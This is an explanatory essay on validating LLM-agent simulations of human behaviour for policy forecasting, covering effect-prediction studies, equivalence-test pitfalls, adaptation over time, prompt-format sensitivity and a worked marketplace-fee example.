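In a July 2026 *Nature* study, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with almost 120,000 American participants. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of imaginary respondents and the messages and questions from each experiment, then compared its simulated answers across the experimental groups. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.81 between predicted and actual effects for the 156 comparisons about which the original researchers had a hypothesis. GPT-4 was better at ranking the messages than at judging the size of their effects. It overestimated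 the effects by a factor of about two, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. Human forecasters also overestimate effect sizes, according to taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, and GPT-4 was much less accurate on 15 large studies that included field experiments.

Newer models can forecast effects without a simulation. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of economics studies and asked them to predict the results, using only papers released after each model's knowledge cutoff. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, with effects measured in standard deviations of the outcome. Always predicting the average effect from the other papers gave 0.035, and always predicting zero gave 0.040. A simulation with thousands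 of agents should at least do better than asking one model a single question.

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions that matter more directly to governments. Its 32 tasks are built from six US household surveys, and 14 involve a response to a policy, an economic shock or a hypothetical change. One is to predict a household's spending after the 2008 stimulus payments, and another is to predict an unemployed worker's status the following month under different durations of unemployment insurance. The model receives the household's characteristics, its past behaviour and the state of the economy. The table shows the error on the ten numerical policy-response tasks, relative to a forecast of no response.

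| Forecaster | Relative error |
| --- | --- |
| XGBoost, trained separately on each task | 0.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.91 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.94 |
| No response | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.43 |

XGBoost, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees, needs data on how other households responded in the same task. Such data don't exist for an untried policy, so Fable 5.1's 14% improvement over predicting no response is the more relevant result. Across all tasks, the models did about as well on data released after their knowledge cutoffs as on earlier data, so memorization probably doesn't fully explain their accuracy. But the models often overestimated how strongly households would respond. When asked what share of a permanent 10% income gain they would spend or donate, the median household answered 5%, while three leading models predicted 30%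 to 40%.

### Passing by predicting nothing

Agents that ignore a rule can still appear to match people if the rule has little effect on people. Researchers often check a simulation with an equivalence test, which it passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the simulated and human effects lies within a chosen margin $\delta$. Shao and colleagues point out that a forecast of exactly zero passes whenever

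$$|b|+1.645\,SE<\delta$$

where $b$ is the human effect and $SE$ is its standard error. In one experiment, telling Americans how many of their compatriots want action on global warming changed their intention to speak up about it by 0.007 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.028. The left side is 0.053, so with a margin of 0.10, a model that never read the message would pass.

With a margin of 0.20, GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 comparisons in Ashokkumar and colleagues' archive. A forecast of zero would also have passed on 42 of those 58 and failed on the other 16. An equally noisy model that ignored the messages would have passed where zero failed only 1.6 times on average, so GPT-4 did respond to the experiments, but the 42 passes it shares with the zero forecast are not evidence of this.

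In the global-warming experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came close to the human result on intentions but not on estimates of other Americans' support. The message raised people's estimates by 0.35 standard deviations and Sonnet's by only 0.065, a gap that a researcher who checked only intentions would have missed.

### Why the first response isn't enough

A frozen simulation can be good enough for a one-time survey, because nobody exploits the participants' answers and the participants don't return a month later having learned from the consequences. In the audit example, developers do learn over time, but they start with the same violation rate whatever the audit rate, so frozen agents would score perfectly on a test in the first cycle. Data from that cycle can't show how fast developers learn, or even whether their violation rate will rise or fall.

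Some HouseholdBench tasks cover longer periods, such as food spending in the year after a job loss. But each prompt includes the household's real recent history, which already reflects whatever the household has learned. A simulation that runs for a year has to generate that history itself, so its errors become part of the next prompt.

Repeated games show the same gap. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may briefly approximate human cooperation but fail to reproduce how that cooperation changes over repeated play. In that study, Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions, so its cooperation rate could match people's only when they also always cooperated.

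### When old behaviour still gives a good forecast

In *Modest policy interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) worked out when a central bank can safely forecast from people's old behaviour. In their model, the money supply grows by an average of 3% or 13% a year, depending on which of two rules is in force. The public sees how fast money is growing but not which rule is in force, and updates its beliefs using Bayes' theorem. A surprise increase in the money supply has a direct effect, calculated as if beliefs stayed the same, and a further effect if people start to suspect that the rule has changed. A forecast from old behaviour includes only the direct effect.

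Leeper and Zha measure how unusual the direct effect is:

$$Z=\frac{\sum_{s=0}^{K-1} C_s\,e_{K-s}}{\sqrt{\sum_{s=0}^{K-1} C_s^2}}$$

Here $e_{K-s}$ is the size of the surprise in month $K-s$, in units of the normal monthly variation, and $C_s$ is the effect of a one-unit surprise $s$ months later. The intervention is modest if $|Z|$ stays well below 2, because people then see nothing unusual and have no reason to change their beliefs.

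If every surprise had the same lasting effect, repeating one of size $e$ for $K$ months would give $Z=e\sqrt{K}$. $Z$ would reach 2 after 16 months if each surprise were half the normal variation, and after 64 months if each were a quarter.

Duration can matter more than size. The table gives the effects on output after four years, in standard deviations of the direct effect.

| Surprise, relative to normal variation | Direct effect | Effect of changed beliefs |
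| --- | --- | --- |
| Two thirds, every month for 4 years | +3.45 | −3.50 |
| One third, every month for 4 years | +1.61 | −0.63 |
| Eight times, for 4 months only | +0.22 | −0.17 |

The first and last interventions have the same total surprise. The long one gradually convinces the public that the rule has changed, and a frozen forecast predicts a boom that doesn't happen. The brief one convinces people almost at once, but they return to their old beliefs when it stops, so a frozen forecast is wrong in the first months and nearly right after four years.

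Leeper and Zha then applied the measure to US data from 1959 to 1998 and found that many interventions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest. The recommended path for US interest rates in 2006 and 2007 in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* is not modest. It depends on large surprises in several consecutive periods, and the public would probably have noticed the pattern.

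People can read a law or a marketplace fee on the first day, so they have less to infer. A frozen forecast of the rule's effects can still hold until they work out a response and carry it out. The forecast horizon must be short compared with the time between model updates, which can be months or, for Cursor, hours. Infrequent retraining also doesn't help if someone rewrites the agents' instructions in the meantime.

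The forecast can also hold because adapting isn't worth the cost. If adapting costs $c$ and then earns $g$ a month, it is profitable within $H$ months only if $gH>c$. If rewriting a pricing agent's instructions costs a firm $500 and earns it $20 a month, the firm needs 25 months to recover the cost. Automatic retraining can reduce the cost of each adaptation to nearly zero, so even a tiny gain makes adapting worthwhile, as in the Trust-and-Split game.

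Finally, there may be nothing to gain, as with Piche and colleagues' frozen Advantage Alignment agents, whose opponents did best by cooperating.

### Five tests

A researcher can check these conditions with a sequence of tests, starting with the cheapest.

| Test | Failure it detects |
| --- | --- |
| Vary an incentive and look for a response | Agents follow a habit and ignore the incentive |
| Use scripted partners with a known best response | Agents notice the incentive but don't find the strategy it rewards |
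| Force one agent to deviate | Agents produce a plausible outcome for the wrong reason |
| Train one agent against the frozen rest | The forecast holds only while nobody learns |
| Hold out a real rule change and compare forecasts before and after people adapt | The simulation gets the speed or direction of adaptation wrong |

Most of the models in the collective-risk game would have failed the first test. The incentive should be one that people respond to strongly. Otherwise, agents that ignore it will still match people.

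The second test is easier to interpret for simulated AI products than for simulated people, because simulated people should miss some best responses, as real people do. Checking whether they miss the same ones requires human data from the same task.

The third test works like Tran and Yu's forced price cut. In the fourth test, the researcher should record the frozen agents' losses as well as their exploitability. If training produces no exploit, the run may have been too short, as with the price war that Tran and Yu's small model failed to learn.

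### A marketplace raises its fee

Here is how the tests might work for an online marketplace. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

The marketplace handles 1,000 orders a day at $100 each, $90 for the item and $10 for shipping. It charges sellers 10% of the item price, or $9,000 a day, and wants to raise the fee to 15%. In a frozen simulation, a few sellers leave, the rest keep their prices, and orders fall to 960 a day. Fee revenue rises by 44% to $12,960 a day.

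Sellers can also move $20 from the item price to the shipping charge, which carries no fee. Buyers pay the same total, but complaints about shipping then cost the seller $2.50 an order. The move saves $2 in fees at the old rate and $3 at the new one, so it is profitable only after the fee increase.

1. The researcher varies the fee from 5% to 30%. More agents leave as it rises, so they do respond to it, and the simulation passes.
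2. The researcher pairs an agent with scripted buyers who look only at the total price. The best response is to leave the prices alone at 10% and move the $20 at 15%. The agent leaves them alone at both fees and fails.
3. The researcher forces one seller to move the $20. Its total price hasn't changed, but its rivals cut their item prices by $6, apparently because they compare only item prices. The simulation could therefore turn a change in labels into a price war.
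4. The researcher trains one seller on its profits. It learns to move the $20 and gains 50 cents an order, while the marketplace loses $3. If every seller did this, revenue would be $10,080 a day, a rise of 12% instead of 44%.
5. The marketplace raised its fee from 10% to 14% in another country after the model's knowledge cutoff. The researcher keeps the results out of the prompts and forecasts them.

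| Change in revenue in the other country | After 1 month | After 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen forecast | +35% | +35% |
| Actual | +33% | +9% |

The frozen forecast is off by 2 percentage points after a month and by 26 after a year, when a forecast of no change would have been closer. Suppose the marketplace can tolerate an error of 10 points and its records show that the error passed that level in the fifth month. The adaptation horizon for that country is then five months. It may be shorter here if more sellers now use automated pricing.

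With these results, the marketplace could use the frozen forecast to plan next quarter's budget but not to choose a permanent fee. It could also change the rule to charge 13.5% of the total price. That would bring in the same $13.50 an order, and sellers would no longer save anything by moving part of the price to the shipping charge. They could still ask buyers to pay them outside the marketplace, so the researcher would need to add that option to the simulation and repeat the tests.

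### Prompt changes that look like adaptation

All five tests compare behaviour, and a small change in the prompt can alter behaviour more than many rules do. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Every agent's role prompt described a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, but the format varied. The cooperation rate of GPT-5.2 agents was 76 percentage points lower when the description was a bulleted list than when it was a paragraph.

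The same comparison gave a gap of about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who tried only the DeepSeek model would have concluded that the format doesn't matter. Showing past rounds as a table or as a story made much less difference, usually under 10 points.

This sensitivity can be mistaken for adaptation. Suppose a researcher describes the frozen agents in paragraphs, but the training program requires bulleted lists. Cooperation could fall by 76 points between the two even if training taught the agents nothing. A developer could make the same mistake by rewriting the prompt to announce a new rule and changing its layout at the same time.

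It can also hide adaptation. Suppose agents cooperate 88% of the time with one format and 12% with the other, and the researcher assigns formats at random to 30 frozen runs and 30 trained runs. The formats alone create a margin of error of about 19 points in the difference between the groups, so a real 15-point drop could easily go unnoticed. Using every format in both groups and measuring the change within each format removes most of this noise. If training lowers cooperation with one format and raises it with another, the researcher should report both results.

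A prompt or model can also start agents so close to a limit that the simulation can't show the full effect of a change. Shao and colleagues studied group discussions in which members had to pool 30 facts. A facilitator led human groups to mention 2.9 more facts. Groups of Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents mentioned 27.2 facts without a facilitator, so they could have gained at most 2.8. Likewise, if a prompt has lowered agents' cooperation rate to 5%, the rate can't fall by another 30 percentage points.

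Tests with scripted partners may not reveal how sensitive the full simulation is to prompt changes. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) proposes measuring the effect of a prompt change twice, once against fixed opponents and once between two language-model agents, and subtracting the first from the second. A positive difference means interaction amplifies the effect.

Some sensitivity to wording is realistic. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates from published results that describing a game as sharing between friends, instead of as business, raises models' cooperation by about 31 points with the same payoffs. People might well treat friends differently too. Ye and colleagues therefore ask researchers to decide in advance which changes are relevant to their claim. If the claim is about cooperation, describing the players as friends could be a relevant change, but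 adding bullet points to the prompt shouldn't be.

### What validation should include

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, point out that researchers have little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about people. Ye and colleagues propose stricter checks for stronger claims. Under their proposal, a simulation that only suggests hypotheses needs modest checks, one that explains why something happens needs more, and one that recommends a policy needs the most. They want evidence from several model families for any general claim about language-model agents. They answer the objection that this is too burdensome by asking researchers to focus on the design choices most likely to affect the claim and state which ones they left untested.

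Shao and colleagues want researchers to choose the quantity and margin first, then check whether the human data are precise enough for any independent simulation to pass the test. For a comparison of two equal groups with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, this requires more than about 136 human participants per group. With a margin of 0.10, it requires about 540. After running the simulation, researchers should test separately whether the agents respond to the treatment and report every outcome they registered.

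A simulation could meet all of these sensible demands and still be wrong a year after a rule takes effect. Its agents could respond correctly on the first day, whatever the prompt format, but never learn to move $20 into the shipping charge. Using a simulation for policy therefore also requires the checks with the trained opponent and the held-out rule change.

Other researchers set preconditions for using simulations in policy that no accuracy score can satisfy. They want the people being simulated to take part, someone to be accountable for how a simulation is built and used, and reports on each simulation's development and deployment. They also say nobody should treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Participation can also help forecasting, since a seller who reads the proposed fee might point out the shipping loophole before the researcher trains any agents.
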